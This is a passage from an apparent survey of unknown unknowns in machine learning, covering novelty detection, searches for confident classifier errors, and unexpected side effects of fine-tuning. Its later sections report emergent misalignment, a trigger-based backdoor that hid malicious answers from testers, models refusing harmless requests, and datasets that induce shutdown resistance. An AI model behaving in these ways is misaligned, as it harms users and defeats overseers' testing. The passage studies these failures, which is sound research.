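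The guarantee assumes that future novel items come from the same distribution as those in the field sample. It covers twigs and unlisted insects already in the stream, even if nobody has noticed them, but not a species that first arrives next year. Liu and colleagues add that the guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose inputs to get past the detector.

### What theory rules out

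Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no detection method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which novel inputs matter. Intuitively, every useful detector accepts some inputs, and novel inputs might look like the ones it accepts.

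Whether a detector can be learned from familiar data depends on how strict the standard for learning is. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a condition that any learnable case must meet and used it to prove that learning is impossible in several scenarios. They note that some practical situations do not meet the assumptions of these proofs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must be enough for every case in a given family, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may differ from case to case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform standard, but someone who doesn't know which case they are in may not know when they have enough data.

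### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detection methods measure properties that often do not show whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Distance methods measure whether the input's features are unusual, and confidence and logit methods measure whether the model is unsure which known class to choose. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because training had not required it to distinguish them. The Mahalanobis distance method detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. A model can also be unsure about a photograph that contains nothing new, because it shows several objects.

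They argue that the usual remedies do not solve this:

- Developers can train the model to be unsure about a collection of outliers. In one test this improved the detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.
- They can add a class for "anything else". A network that knew keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of anything else, recognised bottles and cans as novel but not hamsters and mice.
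- They can measure how uncertain the model is about its own parameters, for instance by how much several models disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though the world still contains as many novel things as before.
- They can estimate how probable an input is under the training data. Li and colleagues found that making such an estimate less accurate sometimes improved detection.

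One reply is to use the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is under a model of the familiar data and under a model of other data. Zhang and Wischik defend this ratio in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. Li and colleagues derive much the same ratio as the quantity a detector should estimate, so the two papers disagree less on this point than the title of Li and colleagues' paper suggests. The difficulty is obtaining the model of other data.

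In *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, Du (2025) trains models on artificial outliers and unlabeled deployment data as well as familiar data. *Trust The Typical* (2026), a paper on language models, argues that artificial outliers fail against unknown unknowns because someone has to anticipate the threat to create them. Unlabeled deployment data partly avoid this objection because nobody has to imagine what they contain, but, as with the insects, they cover only what has already appeared.

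Faulty tests can make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a novelty detector for scanned documents with an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The supposedly novel class, memos, had been in the training data, so the detector correctly treated memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

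But the corrected tests also support Li and colleagues. A program that had seen labeled examples of the novel inputs could separate them from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples did as well. The likely reason is that the features often contain the information needed to detect novel inputs, but without examples nobody can tell which part of it to use. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most informative combinations of features improved the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the combinations that helped with one set of novel images made detection worse on others.

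The criticism shows that these detectors can't be relied on to catch every kind of novelty, but they can still be useful, because an indirect signal can be informative. With the threshold of Liu and colleagues, even a detector that measures the wrong thing will reach the target detection rate for the kinds of novelty in the field sample, though it will raise more false alarms.

### Detection with large pretrained models

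Detectors built on foundation models are very good at easy cases, where the novel images are very different from the known classes. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.99 in such cases for detectors based on language models that also accept images.

Novel inputs that resemble the known classes are still hard to detect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a benchmark published in September 2026, tested 21 scoring methods on classifiers built on eight networks. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best combination of method and network still accepted 64.4% of the novel ones. It used DINOv3-7B, a vision model with about 7 billion parameters. For ResNet-50, a much older and smaller network, the figure was 80.2%.

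Improved versions of the Mahalanobis method, some applied to much richer features, gave the best results for six of the eight networks, although the original had done little better than chance in Dietterich and Guyer's tests. In the cases reported, the improved versions beat the runner-up by only two or three points.

In 2022, Vaze and colleagues concluded that a well-trained classifier with the maximum logit could match more elaborate methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detectors across 56 models and found that a basic level of accuracy generally helps detection, but sophisticated training that raises accuracy further can make detection worse. The best detector also depended on the model, so a team that picks one from a published ranking needs to test it again on its own model.

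Another approach uses vision-language models, which have learned to match images with text. The system compares an image with the names of the known classes and a long list of other words, and rejects the image if one of the other words fits better. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a list drawn from a large dictionary database improved on the best logit-based score for six of eight such models, by between 1.4 and 8.7 points. The list's size and the choice of words appeared to be crucial. Such a system could probably have kept most of the debris out of the insect counts if its list had included "twig" and "leaf". An undescribed species of stonefly would be harder to reject, because it has no name to put on the list.

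## Searching for confident mistakes in a web filter and an image classifier

A novelty detector cannot help with a confident mistake on an input it classifies as familiar. A team can still look for such mistakes before they cause harm. This takes people who know the right answers, and their time is limited, so the team has to decide which inputs they check.

### Why random checks find so little

Attenberg and colleagues worked on filters that keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech or adult content. Usually nobody reports a hateful page that a filter has passed as harmless, whereas a customer eventually complains about credit-card fraud that a bank has missed. Some real kinds of hate speech, such as hatred of dwarves or of data miners, are also so rare that the filter's builders may never have thought of them.

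Suppose 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, and the filter is 95% accurate on both hateful and harmless pages. Of 20,000 random pages, 20 contain hate speech, and the filter catches 19 of them. It also wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless pages. A company that checks pages at random therefore has to read about 20,000 to find one missed case. (The paper prints "95% error rate" in this example, but the figures work only if 95% is the accuracy.)

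People find more errors per page if they read only pages with low confidence scores. This is a common strategy in active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people label next. But these errors are known unknowns, and people who use this strategy miss the pages on which the filter is confidently wrong.

### Paying people to fool the filter

Attenberg and colleagues instead recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to find pages that the filter would get wrong. They needed several attempts to get the incentives right.

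In the first version, workers earned one cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that the filter had misclassified. Trusted judges took between a few minutes and a few hours to check the pages, so workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then showed workers the filter's classification immediately. Workers responded by submitting harmless pages that the filter had flagged as hateful, because those were much easier to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the filter was wrong. The researchers therefore split the job into two tasks, one for offensive pages that the filter passed and one for harmless pages that it flagged. In the task for offensive pages, the system could immediately reject any page that the filter had clearly rated as hateful.

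The final version paid workers more for mistakes that the filter made with higher confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents for a mistake made with nearly 100% confidence and proportionally less for one made with 75% confidence. They also received a small bonus for pages that the filter classified correctly but with low confidence.

For comparison, students checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. This standard procedure finds more errors than plain random sampling because it includes more low-confidence pages. The adult-content filter was wrong on 16% of the sampled pages and on more than 25% of the pages that workers submitted. For the hate-speech filter, the figures were 9% and 27%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the filter had rated an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence. Most of the errors in the random samples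 were on pages that the filter had classified with low confidence.

The percentages count only submitted pages, so they can't be used to compare the effort each method took. Workers saw the filter's verdict before submitting a page and could discard the pages it got right. The severity of the errors is stronger evidence for the method. The researchers could have raised the 16% and 9% by sampling more low-confidence pages, but they would then have found fewer confident mistakes.

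They also tested whether the mistakes formed patterns. They trained a new model, using only pages that workers had found, to separate the offensive pages the filter had passed from the harmless pages it had flagged. The model did well on pages held back from its training, which would be unlikely if every mistake were isolated. A model trained on pages from the random samples did less well, and neither model worked well on the other's pages. The workers had apparently found groups of errors that the standard procedure misses. How best to retrain a filter on such pages remained an open question, because giving extreme cases too much weight can ruin a model.

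### An algorithm that chooses what to check

Workers can bring in pages nobody has collected, but they have to guess where the filter is weak. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed the first algorithm to guide the search. It needs only the classifier's label and confidence score for each input in a fixed pool, plus the right answers from a person for a limited number of those inputs. It does not need the training data or the classifier's internal numbers, so a hospital could use it to examine a system it has bought.

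In one test, the researchers used 25,000 photographs to recreate their example of a classifier trained only on black dogs and non-black cats. They then searched for mistakes among the new photographs that it labeled as cats with more than 65% confidence.

The algorithm first groups the photographs by similar features and similar confidence scores. If the classifier mislabels one photograph in a group, it may mislabel others in that group too. Each group also has a short description, in this case a list of image patches that its members share.

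The algorithm then has to decide which group to draw from next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out to be better. In the search, each group is a machine, and each query has the value

u = (1 for a confident mistake, otherwise 0) − γ × cost

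The cost is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the effort of finding the right answer, and γ sets its weight. In the experiments γ was 0.2 and every photograph had a cost of 1, so finding a mistake added 0.8 to the total and checking a correct answer subtracted 0.2. For text, the cost increased with length.

After one query from each group, the algorithm scores every group by its average value so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, √(2 ln N ÷ n), where N is the total number of queries and n is the number from that group. Suppose that after 50 queries, group A has produced 6 mistakes in 10 queries and group B none in 2. Group A scores 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28, and group B scores −0.20 + 1.98 = 1.78, so the next query goes to group B. If the classifier is also right about the next two photographs from B, the group's score falls to about 1.21, and the algorithm returns to A. The full algorithm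 also gradually gives less weight to a group's older results, because checking a photograph removes it from the group and changes the share of mistakes among the rest.

Lakkaraju and colleagues ran the method on the photographs and on three collections of text, allowing it to check 20% of the candidates. On all four, it came closer to an ideal searcher than random sampling or checking the least confident answers did. It also beat two methods that select the inputs least like the training data, even though those methods had access to the training data. In the photographs, the algorithm drew often from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and less often from a group of white cats, which the training data had covered.

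### When a search is no better than chance

The method assumes that mistakes are concentrated in certain groups. In three of the four tests, the researchers had made this likely by removing whole groups from the training data. In the fourth, they trained a classifier on electronics reviews and tested it on book reviews. The pattern test by Attenberg and colleagues is independent evidence that a real filter's mistakes can also cluster.

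The method also assumes that the features available to the search can distinguish the blind spots from other inputs. The cat-and-dog classifier may have ignored nose shape, but the search can still use it to separate white dogs from white cats. Without such features, finding one mistake doesn't help locate the others. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs as cats, 100 of them wrongly, and no feature available to the search is related to which labels are wrong. Each photograph then has a 10% chance of being a mistake, so 200 queries will find 20 mistakes on average, whatever order the search follows. Lakkaraju and colleagues connect this limit with the "no free lunch" theorem of 1997, according to which all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

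*Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary case in which such a feature is missing. A model predicts from records of online activity whether students will pass a maths course. Most of the students in its training data already knew much of the material and could skip the videos, so the model associates watching few videos with passing. It confidently predicts that a struggling student who watches few videos will pass, so the teachers do not step in, and the student fails. If the records contain nothing related to prior knowledge, a search through them cannot distinguish this student from one who skips the videos because they are too easy. A placement test would supply the missing feature, but somebody first has to suspect that prior knowledge matters.

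### Finding the same blind spot again and again

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave every mistake the same reward, apart from the cost of checking it, so their algorithm does best by drawing repeatedly from whichever group contains the most mistakes. Bansal and Weld (2018) showed in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* that this can yield many similar mistakes. They trained a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs that included no black cats, then looked for cats that it confidently labeled as dogs. The first five mistakes found by the best possible bandit policy were mostly striped tabby cats near a cage. This may have been a real blind spot, which the researchers had not planted, but after two or three such photographs the rest added little.

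They had three objections to the equal reward:

- Another example of a known blind spot earns as much as the first example of a new one.
- Five nearly identical mistakes earn as much as five that show how far a blind spot extends.
- A freak case earns as much as a mistake on a common kind of input.

Bansal and Weld proposed to reward coverage instead. The value of a set of discovered mistakes is

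U = Σ c(x) × (similarity of x to the most similar discovered mistake)

where the sum runs over every input x in the pool and c(x) is the classifier's confidence in its answer for x. The similarity of two inputs is e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance between their features and σ controls how quickly similarity declines with distance. Identical inputs have a similarity of 1, and very different ones a similarity near 0.

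Suppose there are two blind spots with 100 photographs each, all with a confidence of 0.9. A discovered mistake has a similarity of 0.8 to the photographs in its own blind spot and 0.1 to those in the other. The first discovery is worth 0.9 × (80 + 10) = 81. A near-duplicate of that mistake then adds almost nothing, while a mistake from the other blind spot raises the total to 0.9 × (80 + 80) = 144, an increase of 63.

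Their algorithm estimates the chance that each unchecked input is a mistake, multiplies it by the coverage that the input would add, and checks the input with the highest result. The estimates start from the confidence scores and change as people check inputs from the same cluster. Bansal and Weld compared the algorithm with the bandit method and with an upper bound, the score of a similar algorithm that knows in advance where all the mistakes are:

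| Task | Gain in coverage over the bandit | Share of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 24% | 63% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Sentiment of book reviews, after training on electronics | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

The comparison favours the new algorithm, because Lakkaraju and colleagues did not design their bandit algorithm to maximise coverage. On coverage, the bandit did worse than checking the least confident answers. The results show that an algorithm finds more varied mistakes if it is designed to look for them, but not that users understand the classifier better afterwards. For the photographs, Bansal and Weld calculated similarity from raw pixels, so two pictures could count as similar because of their backgrounds.

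Their preference for common mistakes doesn't suit every purpose. An unusual form of hate speech adds little to coverage because few pages resemble it, but one such page can embarrass an advertiser. A company worried about this would have to weight mistakes by the harm they can do.

### Mistakes that the confidence score already predicts

Both algorithms searched for mistakes made with confidence above a threshold, which Lakkaraju and colleagues set at 65%. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) object that many mistakes just above such a threshold are expected. If a classifier's scores are accurate, 30% of its answers at 70% confidence will be wrong, so a search can find many mistakes by luck.

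They therefore divide the number of mistakes found by the number that the scores predict, which is the sum of (1 − confidence) over all the inputs checked. For 100 photographs at 70% confidence, the scores predict 30 mistakes. Finding 30 gives a ratio of 1, which means the search revealed nothing beyond what the scores predicted. Finding 45 gives a ratio of 1.5. Before searching, the researchers adjusted the scores to match the classifier's accuracy on separate data, so that general overconfidence would not inflate the ratio.

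Their own search measures how much a photograph's pixels must change before the classifier changes its answer. It then selects photographs that need unusually little change given how confident the classifier is, because the classifier may be relying on an unreliable detail. This search found mistakes at a higher rate than the classifier's confidence scores predicted.

### People with better guidance, and a public contest

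Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, combined human and automatic search. Their program learns simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident answers. A rule for the cat-and-dog classifier might be "if the animal is white, it is a cat". A bandit algorithm chooses which rules to show workers, who try to produce an example that breaks the rule, such as a white dog. In tests on three datasets, described in *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, this approach found confident mistakes more efficiently than the best earlier method.

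Google ran a public contest called CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning), which Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) describe in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*. Contestants searched a public collection of about 9 million images for unaltered pictures that people can interpret reliably but classifiers get wrong. Each entry paired an image with one of about two dozen labels, such as "bird", "chopsticks" or "nurse". An entry earned points if human raters disagreed with the average score of several models.

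Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, analysed the entries. Ten people had submitted 10,668 different valid pairs of image and label. Raters in the United States, India and Canada then judged whether each label was right. For 38.5% of the pairs, fewer than two-thirds of the raters agreed on an answer. People may disagree, for instance, about whether a drawing of a bird counts as a bird. Of the 6,564 pairs with a clear answer, 710 fooled all six of the models tested and 1,784 fooled none. The most common reason for model errors was that the image showed something that looked like the labelled object, such as a bat that resembles a bird.

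People did not agree on the right answer for more than a third of these entries, so many apparent machine errors can't be called confident mistakes. The figure of 710 also needs some caution, because it counts wrong answers regardless of the models' confidence. All six models were variants of one Google design, so images that fooled all of them might not fool a different kind of model.

### Sorting errors into groups

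Another line of research, called blind-spot discovery or slice discovery, starts with test data that people have already labeled with the right answers. The errors are known, so the task is to find which ones belong together. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines this task as finding a group whose average error exceeds the overall average by a set margin and whose members are as coherent as possible. The test data must be separate from the training data, because a large network may have fitted its training data almost perfectly. This research usually counts any coherent group with low accuracy as a blind spot, even if the model's confidence was also low.

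*HiBug2* (2025) divides the methods into two families. Methods in the older family cluster the errors and then describe each cluster. Domino, for example, uses the vision-language model CLIP to group images with similar content and similar errors, then looks for text that matches each group. PlaneSpot compresses the classifier's own features to two numbers per image, adds the confidence score, and clusters the result.

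In newer methods, a model that accepts both images and text first tags every picture with attributes such as the weather or the colour of an object. A program then looks for combinations of attributes with high error rates. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 760 possible pairs and 9,120 possible triples, so *HiBug2* includes an algorithm for searching them efficiently. With thousands of combinations, some will have high error rates by chance. This approach also has the limit that Lakkaraju and colleagues described, since it can't find a blind spot that depends on an attribute missing from the tags.

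### Are the groups real?

A program that looks for errors can give a false impression of a model. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. The program might return only the 10% that the classifier gets wrong, and a user would conclude that the classifier always fails on such photographs.

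To find out how well these methods work, Plumb and colleagues planted blind spots in classifiers by giving them wrong labels for certain kinds of training images. They began with artificial images of simple shapes, in which the classifier had to detect squares. One blind spot might be all images with both a square and a circle. Because the researchers had generated every image, they could make a complete list of the blind spots. They then repeated the test with photographs, where a blind spot might be "elephants with people". The table gives the average share of planted blind spots that each method found:

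| Method | Artificial images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

The methods did much worse on photographs than on artificial images, even though their groups had to cover only at least 50% of a blind spot in photographs, compared with at least 80% in artificial images. All four methods also found a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had more of them, often because they merged several into one group. This is a practical problem because fixing one blind spot can make another worse.

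PlaneSpot was the researchers' own method, so other teams should check whether it is the best. The drop from artificial images to photographs is more convincing because it affected every method. It is unclear whether planted blind spots resemble natural ones. The classifiers trained on photographs probably also had natural blind spots, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other groups were false alarms.

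### Can people use them?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw the right conclusions from the groups. They used a model that detects objects in everyday photographs and planted no flaws in it. Fifteen computer science students looked at sets of 20 photographs and described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on. Some sets came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's errors. The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy for that type of object.

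By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had done better than Domino in the tests with planted blind spots, which suggests that such tests are a poor guide to how much a method helps people.

Earlier studies had often judged a group by its coherence, meaning how many of its images fit one description. Johnson and colleagues found almost no relation between coherence and correctness. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot. In the zebra example, all the photographs in a group may show zebras with people, even though the model does well on most other photographs of zebras with people.

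People also interpreted the same photographs differently. Three students described each set of photographs from the two methods. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the sets, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the sets, they gave three different descriptions.

The study left out 44 of its 180 descriptions because the researchers found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each. The results therefore provide the least evidence about rare kinds of pictures, which are the hardest for a development team to notice in any other way.

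### Testing each explanation

Johnson and colleagues recommended that users check a description on new images before acting on it, and that tools let them do this immediately and show counterexamples. *VISLIX* (2025) moves in this direction. It presents an interactive system for object detectors that lets users explore groups of images visually and search for others in ordinary language. The paper also criticises automatic captions for often summarising a group too broadly to capture subtle errors.

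*GH-ESD* (2025), from a team that includes Apple researchers, makes the check part of the method. A language model proposes possible causes of failure, including relations between objects. For example, a detector might miss a person partly hidden by a bicycle. A model that accepts images and text then finds matching cases, and a statistical test checks whether errors increase among them. The test should filter out many explanations that sound plausible but are wrong, though it cannot add any that the language model never proposed.

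A description can also be accurate without explaining the errors. Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, which may use entirely different features from the classifier being examined. *CB-SLICE* (2026) avoids this by working with concept bottleneck models, which first estimate understandable concepts, such as "has stripes", and then calculate their answer from them. Errors grouped by concept are directly connected to how the model reached its answer, but the method only works with models built this way.

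These searches still use human judgement. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to classifiers that detect toxic language, and has a person confirm whether selected errors belong to the same group. *GH-ESD* comes with a new benchmark of failure groups defined by experts. Such a benchmark can measure how many of those groups a method finds, but estimating how many blind spots remain undiscovered requires different methods.

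## Unexpected side effects of training in language models

These searches examine a model after training, but training itself can also cause failures in behaviour that nobody expected it to affect. In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, they then turn it into a useful assistant with much smaller sets of examples and ratings. Fine-tuning is further training on a small dataset, often to teach one skill. Developers usually check whether the model has learned that skill, but they have less reason to check behaviour that seems unrelated.

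### Insecure code and malicious advice

In the best-known case, published in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT. The training data consisted of 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that hackers could exploit. Nothing in the data marked the code as insecure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. One answer called for AI to enslave humans. Another advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means a mismatch between a model's behaviour and human values.

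The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, was affected less, and GPT-4o mini gave no such answers unless the question asked for code.

The commentary *On Emergent Misalignment* describes the paper's further experiments, which narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code if the user in each example asked for it for a computer security class, so the code alone cannot be the cause. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. That model gave malicious answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

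### Had anyone expected it?

In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, his account of the discovery, Betley attributes it largely to luck. He was studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and the insecure code experiment was a low priority. OpenAI's automatic check rejected the training file, so he removed suspicious-looking examples until it passed. The effect is very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, and he thinks he would probably have missed it with the smaller set. He then asked the model how aligned it was with human values, although the experiment was about code, and its answers were surprisingly low. A colleague suggested checking whether the model really was misaligned. The question that exposed the misalignment asked for the model's thoughts on humans and AI. The final wording of that question produces a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone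 who asks it ten times has about a 40% chance of seeing one.

After the paper came out, some people called the result obvious. The team had expected this, so it had asked researchers who did not know the results to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of real results and plausible alternatives. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

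The researchers in the survey judged outcomes that someone else had written down, rather than making their own predictions. This probably makes the evidence stronger, because people who are surprised by a result when they read it on a list are unlikely to have thought of it themselves. The designers had clearly not foreseen this failure. It is less clear that the model had no information about it, because it rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100 when Betley's team asked. That rating could serve as a warning, but nobody had a reason to ask for it before the failure was found.

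### Competing explanations

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, offers an explanation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to interpret. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened them. Strengthening ten of these features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening them suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The feature with the strongest effect corresponds to a "toxic persona". On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies a malicious one.

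*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this view. In its experiments, removing a small group of persona-related directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding those directions to a model without the fine-tuning produced rates of up to 45.4%.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Fine-tuned models gave more malicious answers to prompts closer to the data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Rewriting the data in a different format, for example turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half. They also compared the internal direction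 associated with misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data. The directions were similar for medical and financial advice (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04).

This last result is hard to explain if a single persona is behind every case, though particular features can still control the behaviour in particular models. The distance measure is also limited as a warning, because someone first has to suspect what the side effect is. The researchers selected prompts that a model could answer in an evil way and then scored the answers for evil, so distance predicts where a known side effect will appear.

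Another proposal, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues, is that a model learns to be broadly bad because training reaches that solution more easily than the narrow one.

It is unclear how often ordinary data would cause emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that artificial questions and answers reliably caused it, but human-written documents with the same content did not. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code. But in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a similarly quick recovery depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that a single misalignment rate can hide large changes in individual behaviours. Its tests of eight models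 found no clear relation between a model's size and its susceptibility, although the first experiments had suggested that larger models might be more vulnerable. Developers who want to predict emergent misalignment therefore have to consider details, such as length and format, that seem unrelated to safety.

### Behaviour attached to the wrong cue

Less dramatic side effects occur in widely used models. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) traces them to the way developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks. One chunk may teach a model to write code, another to refuse dangerous requests and another to correct mistakes. Each chunk demonstrates a behaviour but rarely shows when the model should not use it. If the requests in the coding chunk happen to use formal language, the model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. The classifier that learned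 colour instead of noses and whiskers made a similar mistake, but here the misleading cue triggers a whole way of responding.

When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the right answer. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey. GPT-5.1 turned a few sentences about what to do in different kinds of weather into a computer program.

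To find such cases, Murray and colleagues built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). A user gives it a rubric that describes a failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user. SURF also has a list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian", which the researchers extracted from a public post-training dataset. It then repeats four steps:

1. It draws up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. SURF typically makes 360 prompts this way in each round.
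2. It sends the prompts to the model under test, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far. Each attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it.
4. It draws attributes for the next round in proportion to their weights.

Suppose SURF has kept two Russian prompts, one about cars that scored 90 and one about cooking that scored 60. The weights are 150 for Russian (90 + 60), 90 for cars and 60 for cooking, so SURF will draw them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Like the bandit algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues, SURF concentrates on what has worked, but it writes new inputs instead of choosing from a fixed pool.

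The researchers searched for five failures in leading models of late 2025. The table gives the percentage of the 75 prompts from each search that produced the failure:

| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 |
| Ignoring the user's other needs, such as distress | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 |
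| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 |
| Needless code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Needless maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 |

These prompts are the most successful ones a search found, so the percentages do not show how often ordinary users meet these failures. Outside the maths search, though, the failures generally recurred tens of percent of the time when Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. For Tülu 3, a model with public training data, the researchers could often trace a failure to a specific pattern in that data.

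SURF cannot look for a failure that nobody has described. It finds unforeseen triggers for foreseen failures, so it covers only some unknown unknowns. A broad rubric can cover failures that nobody would think to test for. For example, a rubric about ignoring distress covers a model that mistakes children for donkeys. SURF is also unlikely to find a trigger that no combination of its listed attributes suggests. It could probably have found emergent misalignment quickly with a rubric about malicious advice, but before 2025 few developers would have thought to use one on a model they had just taught to write code.

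### Measuring how surprising a dataset is

A dataset meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7, a released model, unexpectedly made it more dishonest, and Anthropic left that part of the training out of the next version, as *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that creates such cases so that they can be studied systematically. The system searches for small datasets, typically of about 150 questions and answers, that read like ordinary training data but make a model more likely to show a chosen behaviour. The eight behaviours include recommending self-harm, resisting shutdown and responding as if it were the nineteenth century.

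Ye and colleagues measure how surprising a side effect is by how often auditors fail to predict it from the dataset. In the open-ended version, Claude Opus 4.8 lists four possible side effects, and another model judges how close the best guess comes. In the multiple-choice version, three GPT-5.6 models each choose from a list that includes the right answer, and the surprise score is the share that choose a wrong answer. This method is stricter than the survey by Betley's team because the auditors must predict the result before learning it.

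The search produced 6,575 datasets. All three multiple-choice auditors missed the behaviour in 20% of them, and in the open version, none of the four guesses matched it in 19%. One dataset contained everyday questions with no sign of distress, yet a model trained on it answered criticism with repetitive apologies. The researchers developed the datasets on a very small model, but 72% had the intended effect on all five other models they tried. Among the datasets that all three auditors got wrong, 53% did.

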